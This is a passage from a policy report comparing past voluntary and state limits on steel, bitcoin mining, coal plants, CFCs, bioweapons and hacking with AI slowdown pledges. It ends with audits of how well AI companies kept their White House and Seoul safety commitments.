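| Year | Steel output (million tonnes) | Stage of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 808 | Local governments report meeting the first target |
| 2018 | 928 | Government reportedly meets the 150-million-tonne target |
| 2020 | 1,065 | Final year of the original plan |
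| 2024 | 1,005 | Government suspends its scheme for replacing old mills |
| 2025 | 961 | Government proposes stricter replacement rules |

The 2018 figure comes from Cardenas (2019), *Death of the Zombie Steel Firms and Reduction of Steel Excess Capacity*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). Official statistics probably missed much of the illegal mills' output, so part of the early growth may be production that moved from illegal to legal mills. But output grew by about a third between 2016 and 2020, which is too much for this shift to explain fully.

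The target was shallow in Downs and his co-authors' sense, because mills could meet it without making less steel. In April 2016 an industry ministry official said that the cuts would leave about 1.13 billion tonnes of capacity in 2020, when he expected China to need 630 to 700 million tonnes a year (Business Recorder, *China to cut steel capacity to 1.13 billion tonnes by 2020*, 2016). Capacity in 2025 was 1.136 billion tonnes, according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*.

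Later rules had the same weakness. From 2021, companies that wanted to build a new steel mill generally had to close more capacity than they added. Many offered old plants that were idle or barely running, which officials came to call "phantom capacity". The government suspended the scheme in 2024. Its October 2025 proposal would require companies to prove that the old plant had been in sustained operation and, for conventional steelmaking, to close 1.5 tonnes of capacity for each tonne they add.

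A limit on the number of AI chips a company owns could fail in this way, since the company could retire its oldest chips and train larger models on the rest. A limit on the computing power used in a single training run would be harder to satisfy only on paper. Beijing would also have fewer companies to watch, since only a few Chinese companies can train a frontier model, while inspectors found 63 illegal steelmakers in one province. Central officials could therefore deal with AI companies directly instead of relying on provinces that profit from them.

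The biggest steel companies eventually had a reason to support the limit. Cardenas notes that Chinese steelmakers lost a reported $10 billion in 2015 and made $45.3 billion in 2018. Large AI developers might similarly welcome a rule that shut down their smaller competitors, but it could leave the most dangerous models unrestricted.

### A ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialized computers that process transactions. In June 2021 the Chinese government banned mining nationwide, citing environmental concerns, according to Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* (2022). Unlike steel, bitcoin offered the leadership little that it wanted, and people could also use it to move money outside official control.

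The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the computing power used for bitcoin mining fell from about 75 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021. Rauchs (2021) pointed out in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that the share was falling sharply even before China banned mining. The estimate dropped to zero in July 2021 but was back at 21 per cent between September 2021 and January 2022, which the Centre attributes to covert mining.

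Cambridge's estimate of zero is probably wrong. It relies on mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computers and share the earnings, to report where their members are. Miners in China seem to have used foreign internet connections to hide their location until they thought it was safe to stop, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. If so, the ban cut China's share by a little more than half but never ended mining there. Some miners may have stayed hidden, in which case even 21 per cent is too low.

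Miners who defied the ban also earned more for a time. The bitcoin network pays out new coins at a roughly constant rate however many miners there are, so those who kept going received the coins that would have gone to those who stopped.

Much of the mining industry moved abroad. Between April and August 2021 the American share of mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 per cent, according to Rauchs. The network's total computing power later reached a new record. The ban therefore changed where mining took place more than how much took place. A Chinese company that faced a domestic limit on training AI could likewise rent computers abroad, unless the limit also covered its operations there.

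Bitcoin mining resembles AI more closely than steelmaking does, because mining and AI both need large numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But a miner can split the work among hundreds of small sites that barely communicate. Training a frontier model usually takes many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so developers keep them in one place or a few closely linked ones, which are harder to hide. Covert mining is therefore a better guide to how people might keep running banned models that others had trained than to how they might train new ones.

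### Coal plants abroad

On 21 September 2021 Xi Jinping told the United Nations General Assembly that China "will not build new coal-fired power projects abroad" (translation quoted in Li, Li and Bo, *China's overseas energy investments after the 'No Coal' pledge*, 2022). China was then the largest public funder of such plants and was planning 67 of them in more than a dozen countries, according to *15 China-backed coal plants cancelled since Xi's ban on new projects* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022).

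Xi did not explain what counted as a new plant under China's pledge to end coal power overseas. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, counted 45 Chinese-backed plants not yet under construction, totalling 57 gigawatts. By its reading, 32 of them clearly had to stop because they had neither finance nor a construction contract, while the rest might go ahead under deals already signed. Officials later issued instructions for projects at different stages. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China's pledge to end coal power overseas, one year on*, these still left doubts about plants that had finance but were not under construction, and about "captive" plants, which supply a particular industrial site.

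The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group based in Helsinki, has tracked the results:

| Date | Cancelled since the pledge (gigawatts) | Plants that went ahead or might still |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 12.8 | 7.6 gigawatts operating during 2022 |
| August 2023 | 36 | 18.1 gigawatts operating |
| 2024 | 42.8 | 49.5 gigawatts planned or under construction |
| 2025 | 59.3 | 31.4 gigawatts planned or under construction |

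Cancellations slowed to 5.6 gigawatts in 2024, while another 7.9 gigawatts began operating, according to CREA's *Three years later*. Developers cancelled a further 16.4 gigawatts in 2025, according to Nesan, Qiu and Wang's *Four years on* (2025). By then they had cancelled nearly two gigawatts for every one still planned or under construction. Many of the surviving projects predate the pledge. Dialogue Earth's *China's overseas coal projects persist* counted 52 such plants in 2024.

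China has largely kept its word on a narrow reading, but has repeatedly broken it on the strictest one. Outsiders can at least argue from the same facts, because a small research group can count the plants without China's help. A coal plant takes years to build, needs permits from a foreign government and is visible from the air.

It is less clear how much China's pledge not to build new coal plants abroad achieved by itself. The early cancellations came as funding dried up and host countries asked for cleaner alternatives, according to CREA's study of the first seven months. Some of these plants would probably have failed anyway. China also gave up little by making the pledge, because it could still build coal plants at home, where its own electricity supply was at stake.

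A promise to build nothing new would be easier to evade with AI models than with power stations. Anyone can tell whether a power station is there, but a company that had promised to train no new frontier models could describe a much more capable model as an update to an old one. A useful pledge would have to define how much extra training, or how large a gain in ability, turns an update into a new model. A government that promised only not to sell dangerous models abroad could still build them for itself.

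### A banned gas that blew across the sea

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam until governments agreed to phase it out because it destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on such chemicals, production was supposed to end worldwide by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount in the atmosphere had been falling much more slowly since 2012 than expected. They suspected a source in eastern Asia but could not locate it more precisely.

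Two monitoring stations that are at times downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, recorded rising levels of CFC-11 in the air that reached them. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced the rise to eastern China, using weather data and computer models to simulate how plumes of gas travel and work out which emissions would best explain the readings. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher between 2014 and 2017 than a few years before, and the increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

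The Chinese government then cracked down, and the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere resumed its decline, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case*. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) found that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because of prompt reporting followed by action from Chinese industry and government.

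That caution is sensible, because the timing does not fit perfectly. Park and colleagues date the fall in production to 2017 and 2018, but the first public report appeared only in May 2018. Part of the fall may therefore have come from something else, such as the wave of surprise environmental inspections that accompanied the steel campaign. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *China's Supply-side Structural Reform* (2018) says the environment ministry gained more power to investigate regions and companies without warning.

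Foreign measurement also came late, and the illegal producers operated for several years before anyone identified them. Foam and other products in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more of the gas than before 2013, and it will leak out slowly. Eastern China accounted for only about half of the unexpected global increase in emissions. The rest has been harder to trace because large parts of the world have no monitoring station downwind, though the treaty's members have since begun to extend the network. *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (Science News, 2019) quotes an atmospheric scientist who had not worked on the study as saying that it demonstrated "the need for verification and continued vigilance".

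Factories were violating a treaty the Chinese government had signed, and Beijing had no reason to protect them. The gas had no military value, cheap substitutes existed, and the scandal embarrassed the government. A foreign complaint was enough because Chinese leaders learned from it about violations they were already willing to stop.

Training an AI model emits no distinctive gas that could be detected in another country. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The closest equivalent to Gosan may be the models that many Chinese developers publish for anyone to download. Foreign researchers can use these to measure how fast Chinese AI is improving without asking permission. If a promised slowdown were real, published models should improve more slowly, but this test would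 miss a laboratory that kept its best model secret.

### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The country gave up fairly little with this unilateral decision, because it could deter an attack with nuclear weapons and its chemical and biological programmes had become a public controversy at home.

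Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it changed its position and negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries signed in 1972, therefore banned weapons that could be developed in ordinary-looking laboratories but gave no one the right to inspect those laboratories.

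The Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever, and reports that it continued under the Russian Federation into at least the 1990s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and kept the programme going.

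Historians know far less about the Soviet breach than about Nixon's decision. Many of the American documents are public, but the Soviet ones remain classified, and the officers who ran the programme have either kept silent or denied its purpose. Most of the information comes from scientists who worked in the civilian part, some of whom defected. Soviet government statements were not a reliable alternative. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how, from 1949 until the late 1980s, Moscow falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons.

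American intelligence also undermined the country's promise by feeding Moscow false information suggesting that the United States had kept a secret biological programme after Nixon's announcement. Soviet leaders intensified their own work in January 1973, at about the time this information reached them. The documents are closed, so nobody can tell whether the deception caused the expansion. Either way, a government that wants rivals to believe in its restraint has to keep its intelligence services from contradicting it.

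State direction gave the Soviet government the means to keep the promise, since it owned the laboratories, employed the scientists and faced no competing firms. It used the same powers to break the promise on a huge scale and hide the breach for about two decades. In the rule p × F ≥ G, outsiders had little chance of proving a breach (p), the penalty (F) was small, and the gain (G) may have grown once the United States had disarmed.

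Of these cases, biological research is the closest parallel to secret AI development by governments. Both use the same ordinary scientific equipment for peaceful and dangerous work, and in both a small number of people can create something very destructive. But AI needs large amounts of computing power, which foreign governments may notice. Many AI developers also sell their models to the public, although a government could still keep a military version secret.

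### A promise about hacking

By 2015 the United States had spent years accusing Chinese state hackers of stealing trade secrets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. That September, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping declared that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), this was the first time a Chinese leader had accepted the American distinction between spying for national security and spying for companies.

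The promise not to steal secrets for companies required little of the United States, whose officials said they did not do so anyway, but keeping it could have hurt Chinese companies badly. It also left room for evasion because it still allowed spying for security reasons, and designs for engines or chips can serve both an army and a company.

The United States had penalties ready for Chinese hacking. In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and an executive order of April 2015 allowed President Obama to impose sanctions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, Obama had these powers in mind when a reporter asked whether he was satisfied with China's steps. The report also mentions doubts about whether the agreement reflected the intentions of the Chinese military, which did much of the hacking.

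The agreement at first seemed to restrain economic spying, though The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing is curbing industrial spying on the West* recalls that many observers had scoffed at the idea. A year later, Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* said that much of the tension over hacking had eased. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but it dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. The American charges and Xi's campaign to tighten control over the military may have done as much as the promise to reduce the spying.

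The improvement did not last. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to lose. Hacked companies have a strong reason to look for the culprit, which gives outsiders more evidence than they had about Soviet laboratories. But victims may miss a skilful intruder, so a fall in detected hacking can mean that the hackers have become better at hiding.

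A promise to slow AI would have no such victims to report an early breach. The first harm might come only after a dangerous model had escaped or somebody had used it in an attack. But the 2015 agreement suggests that China may change its behaviour for a while when the United States makes a specific demand and threatens a specific penalty.

### When the leaders want the limit themselves

The answers to the same questions differ widely from case to case:

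| Limit | Who gained by breaking it | Who could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel capacity | Mills and local governments | Beijing's inspectors, who relied partly on local reports | Reported target met, but output rose |
| Bitcoin mining | Miners | Cambridge researchers, through mining pools | Mining fell by more than half, then partly recovered |
| Coal plants abroad | Builders and lenders | Foreign researchers | Many cancellations, while older projects continued |
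| CFC-11 | Illegal factories | Foreign monitoring stations | Emissions rose, then fell after exposure |
| Biological weapons | Soviet government | Almost nobody | Soviet Union broke the treaty in secret |
| Commercial hacking | Chinese companies and spies | Victims, security companies and American intelligence | Fewer detected break-ins, then new accusations |

Foreign measurement made a difference even within one province. Hebei's officials met their steel targets while its mills produced 229 million tonnes in the first eleven months of 2020, despite a plan to limit capacity to 200 million, according to Business Recorder's *China 2020 crude steel output rises to 1.05bn T* (2021). Hebei was also one of the main sources of illegal CFC-11, and those emissions fell. Local officials wrote the steel reports themselves, but CFC-11 was measured from a South Korean island, where they could not change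 the readings. The comparison is imperfect because steel mattered far more than foam to Hebei's economy.

Measurement did not prevent violations when the leaders themselves wanted to break the promise. Western governments strongly suspected a violation after Sverdlovsk, but they could not impose penalties heavy enough to make the Soviet Union stop. In the four industrial cases, the Chinese government either wanted the limit or lost little by it. The worst failure came from the government with the most complete control over the people it had promised to restrain. This pattern rests on six cases, and an analyst can easily decide after the fact that a government never really wanted something it gave up.

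AI is not closely comparable to any of the industries that Beijing limited. The Chinese leadership wants AI for economic growth and military strength, which it never sought from bitcoin. If it came to believe that an AI limit would favor the United States, its control over Chinese laboratories could help it cheat. If it came to see uncontrolled AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it would have a motive like the one behind the bitcoin mining ban, and far fewer companies to police. China's strict rules on what chatbots may say already reflect a similar motive.

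The American government would face similar temptations if it ran its own secret AI project. Nixon could end the biological weapons programme by order because the state owned it, and he did so partly because his generals advised that they could manage without it. No president could count on such advice about AI. An American breach would probably be discovered eventually, but a rival would want to know within months. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no inspectors.

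## Past cases of industries and scientists limiting themselves

Companies and scientists have also promised to limit their own technologies before any law required it. The American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making a widely used family of chemicals if research showed they were harmful. European carmakers promised to cut their cars' carbon dioxide emissions, and molecular biologists postponed experiments they feared might be dangerous. They all worked in market economies, where a regulator, a court or a research funder could later turn a promise into an obligation.

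### DuPont's promise about CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, and Chinese factories later made one of them, CFC-11, illegally. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

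DuPont officials pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", and a newspaper advertisement repeated the promise in June 1975. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale", according to Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont*. DuPont could decide for itself which research was credible, so its pledge was as loose as Anthropic's 2026 pause pledge. DuPont also asked Congress to delay regulation for two or three years until scientists knew more.

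Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, while European producers went on selling them. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of this one-sided limit.

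In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate the other uses too, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 per cent of the ozone layer. DuPont helped organize a lobby group against the plan. The Academy then cut its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the new Reagan administration had little interest in regulating. DuPont never withdrew its promise, but it now ended its research into substitutes, on which it had spent about $70 million in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

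A scientific discovery and a lawsuit revived the issue. British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act. The settlement required the EPA to decide by 1986 whether to limit American CFC production, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit and estimated that it could introduce substitutes in about five years with the right incentives. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 1998.

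DuPont still refused to stop making CFCs altogether. Early in March 1988, three senators reminded the company of its old pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the science did not show "the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". In mid-March an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3 per cent over some densely populated areas. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, 1988). It gave no date at first, but later set a date of 1996, then moved it up to the end of 1994.

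### Why historians disagree about DuPont's motives

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. Years later, it told Congress that it had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally", more than two years before the treaty required a phase-out. The timing supports its claim to have followed the science, since Heckert changed his position within three weeks and the panel's report was the main event in between.

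Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont's commercial interests mattered at least as much. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, so CFC prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price of CFCs, but few customers would pay that while they could still buy CFCs. A treaty that restricted every producer would create a market for the substitutes. On this view, DuPont made its real decision in 1986, and the 1988 announcement only sped it up.

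Some versions of this story also claim that DuPont already had substitutes ready. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that this was wrong. He said DuPont did no further research between 1979 and 1986, and made its important advances after governments had agreed to the 50 per cent cut, because it feared the coming rules. He traced the mistake to a 1993 article that relied on executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. Maxwell appears to have co-written that article, but the argument in his later paper with Briscoe requires only that DuPont knew of promising chemicals and trusted its laboratories to develop them before its competitors could.

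Falkner doubts that the science left DuPont no choice in 1988. He argues that the panel's findings did not settle whether CFCs had caused the ozone loss, and that DuPont could have kept defending the 50 per cent cut, as most of its customers did. In his account, its managers saw which way the debate was going and wanted to influence how the phase-out would work.

DuPont's behaviour in 1980 helps us weigh these accounts. DuPont fought the EPA that year, even though the predicted ozone loss was far larger than the loss the panel measured in 1988. By 1988 scientists had measured a loss instead of only predicting one, which fits DuPont's explanation. But by then the treaty also bound DuPont's European competitors, and Congress was considering faster cuts. The panel's report probably explains why DuPont acted that week, but DuPont could afford to do so because of the treaty.

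CFC producers also gave up fairly little. DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year, and at Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, CFCs brought in only 0.5 per cent of revenue. An AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would find it much harder to give up its frontier models, because it has little else to sell.

### The carmakers' 140 grams

In 1995 the average new car in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted to cut this to 120, partly through voluntary commitments. European carmakers had lobbied hard against legislation, according to *European Parliament and Member States Reach Agreement on Cars and CO2* (2008), a statement by the environmental campaign group Transport & Environment. In 1998 their trade association, ACEA, promised an average of 140 grams by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the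 same promise for 2009, and the three groups together sold about 90 per cent of the EU's new cars, according to DieselNet, a website that tracks emission rules.

The members of each association had to meet the target collectively, so a company that sold heavier cars could hope that others would make up the difference, and nobody could say which company was breaking the promise. The agreement was an exchange of letters with the Commission and included no fines.

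It also left most of the work until the end. ACEA's own summary, reproduced by the Spanish energy agency IDAE, gave an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. Carmakers could reach that by cutting emissions by 2 to 2.6 grams a year, but they would then have to cut 5 to 6 grams a year to reach 140 by 2008. The average was 163 in 2004, so the industry could look as if it was on course when it had fallen well behind a steady path:

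| Year | Average for new cars (grams per kilometre) | Steady path to 140 in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | 186 |
| 2004 | 163 | 154 |
| 2007 | 158 | 144 |
| 2008 | about 154 | 140 |

Carmakers had therefore delivered about 70 per cent of the promised cut by the deadline. Engines had become more efficient, but cars also became significantly bigger and more powerful between 1995 and 2004, according to EUbusiness. Each company had a reason to sell buyers the larger cars they wanted, despite the association's promise.

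The breach was easy to detect because regulators tested every new model and published the average, but there was almost no penalty. When the European Parliament (2007) debated the shortfall, some members wanted to punish the carmakers, but one speaker pointed out that "the manufacturers have broken no laws".

The Commission had announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law, and the EU agreed on one in December 2008. The law set an average of 130 grams, which took full effect only in 2015, and a fine on every car sold for each gram above the limit. Each manufacturer had its own target, so it could no longer rely on its competitors unless they agreed to pool their results. Transport & Environment reasonably called the law a postponement, since it gave carmakers seven more years to get most of the way to a target they had already missed.

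The law did speed up progress. New cars averaged about 127 grams in 2013, two years early. Emissions on the road fell by less, because carmakers had become better at passing the official laboratory test. Emissions had also started falling faster in 2008 and 2009, before the limits applied. Carmakers may have been preparing for the law, but the recession also led people to buy smaller cars.

### The recombinant DNA pause

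By 1973 biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria able to live in the human gut might acquire genes from a cancer virus and escape from a laboratory.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, including Berg and Baltimore, asked colleagues around the world to join them in postponing two types of experiment. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would insert genes from animal viruses. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed a pause until researchers had evaluated the hazards and called for an international meeting to begin that work.

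The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. The scientists agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain on hold.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause. It lasted only seven months, covered two types of experiment and left researchers plenty of other work. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent it. Scientists also build careers by publishing, so a secret result would have done little for its author, and publishing it would have revealed the violation. Nobody inspected laboratories, however, so the evidence of compliance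 comes from what researchers published and what their colleagues heard.

Scientists had little financial incentive to break the pause at first. The Asilomar Conference's summary statement noted that the techniques had no practical application yet, though it predicted many. Stanford University applied for a patent in November 1974, during the pause, naming Cohen and Boyer as the inventors, so some people already saw the techniques' commercial value. But neither the patent nor the work behind it depended on the suspended experiments.

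In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biological research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants. The NIH could relax the rules without a new law, and it did so as researchers gained experience and the dangers looked smaller. Private companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, but many chose to.

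In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other teams to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The journal Science revealed the breach within months, and a Senate committee questioned the scientists. Insulin had an obvious market, so researchers had more to gain from breaking the rules than they had during the pause three years earlier.

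### When the law has to stand behind a promise

The cases differ in how many people had to hold back, how visible cheating was, how much money was at stake and how seriously the promisers feared regulation:

| | DuPont | Carmakers | Biologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | One company, among a handful of large producers | Most of the world's large carmakers | A small number of laboratories |
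| Could outsiders see cheating? | Production was visible, but DuPont judged the evidence | Yes, for the industry as a whole | Mostly, through publications |
| Money at stake | $600 million in yearly sales, with low profits | Sales of larger cars | Little during the pause |
| Threat of regulation | Faded after 1980, returned by 1986 | Faded after the 1998 promise, returned in 2007 | Funders could impose rules |
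| Result | Kept the promise 13 years later | Missed the target, then a law followed | Kept the pause |

The claim that voluntary limits work mainly when backed by law fits two of the three cases well. DuPont researched substitutes when regulation looked likely, stopped when the threat receded and resumed when it returned. The carmakers made slow progress while they were bound only by their own promise. The biologists are a partial exception, since they paused before anyone could force them to, but their pause was short and required little sacrifice. Three cases cannot prove a rule, and Johnson Wax also gave up CFC aerosols three years before the federal ban, though this was easy because other propellants were available and customers were already turning against CFCs.

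So a company may keep a cheap promise without any law, but it usually needs enforcement to keep an expensive one. Responsible Care and corporate climate targets, which carried few or no penalties, also suggest this. AI companies' promises to slow down would be expensive and involve several competitors, so they are more like the carmakers' promise than the biologists' pause.

Threatening a company with regulation may also produce a promise without changing its behaviour. The carmakers' agreement took the place of a law for nearly a decade. Carmakers would have had a reason to move faster if legislators had set the 2003 target on a steady path to 140 grams and kept a bill ready to take effect automatically when the industry missed it. A voluntary AI accord could similarly weaken safety if it leads a legislature to stop working on binding rules.

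DuPont faced a more durable threat because the EPA could not drop the issue. The Reagan administration did not want to extend the rules on CFCs, but an environmental group had sued the EPA and won a deadline. That gave the administration a reason to seek a treaty, since rules that applied only in the United States would have put American companies at a disadvantage. Independent courts that can hold a regulator to a deadline are a strength of the market-driven systems that have them, and China lacks such courts.

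Government involvement does not always make a promise stricter, though. DuPont planned to stop making CFC refrigerants at the end of 1994, a year before the treaty required it. The Clinton administration asked it to continue through 1995, and DuPont agreed, according to Supermarket News. Its spokeswoman said the company had already invested more than $500 million in alternatives, so DuPont stood to gain from a quick end to CFCs.

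## Audits of AI companies' safety promises

European regulators tested every new model of car, so anyone could see how far the carmakers had missed their target. No regulator keeps a similar record of AI companies' safety commitments. University researchers and non-profit groups have tried to compile one by listing the companies' promises and looking for evidence that they kept them.

### The White House commitments

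In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to make eight voluntary commitments. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to help people recognize AI-generated sound and images. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but no Chinese company took part. The White House attached no penalties and did not set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

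In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

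The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent, and Apple came last with 13. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
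| Researching risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Using AI on problems such as climate change and disease | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues scored the software company Palantir inconsistently. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir gets no points for protecting its weights and 23 per cent if it gets all of them. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. These companies may still have protected their weights, since a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Several of them also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

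The low score for testing is harder to excuse, because testing was central to the promise and a published summary reveals little confidential information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk the commitment listed. They were also the only companies to show that they had shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models.

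Some of the high scores mean very little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling sound and images, but half of the sixteen did not make models that produce either, so they kept the promise automatically. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same government consortium. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, even though encryption prevents anyone from detecting images of child abuse on its platforms. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, because the commitment said only that companies would work on "protecting children".

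The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent in the audit, and those that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments. If so, the promises may have changed their behaviour very little. The audit had no comparison group, unlike King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care.

### The Seoul commitments

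The promise that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check because it had a deadline. Sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out what level of risk a company considers intolerable and how it will stay below that level. The companies also made what was in effect a pause pledge. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

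Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the South Korean company Naver published their frameworks before 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. xAI released a draft on the day of the deadline and said an updated version would follow within three months, but it took six. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, judged that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component" of the promise.

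Four more companies signed after the summit. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit organization that tests frontier models. Sorting its list by country shows a clear difference:

| Where the company is based | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework |
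|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Other countries | 6 | 3 |

The three Chinese signatories were Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), 01.AI and MiniMax. This comparison is the most direct one available, because companies from both countries made the same written promise with the same deadline. But it covers only three Chinese companies, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. The Chinese government also had little to do with the promise, so the result shows how Chinese companies treat commitments to foreign governments. They may treat commitments to Beijing very differently.

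Some published frameworks also fell short of the promise. By METR's count, only six of the twelve set conditions for halting both a model's development and its deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The first four companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the field's youth only partly explains the low scores.

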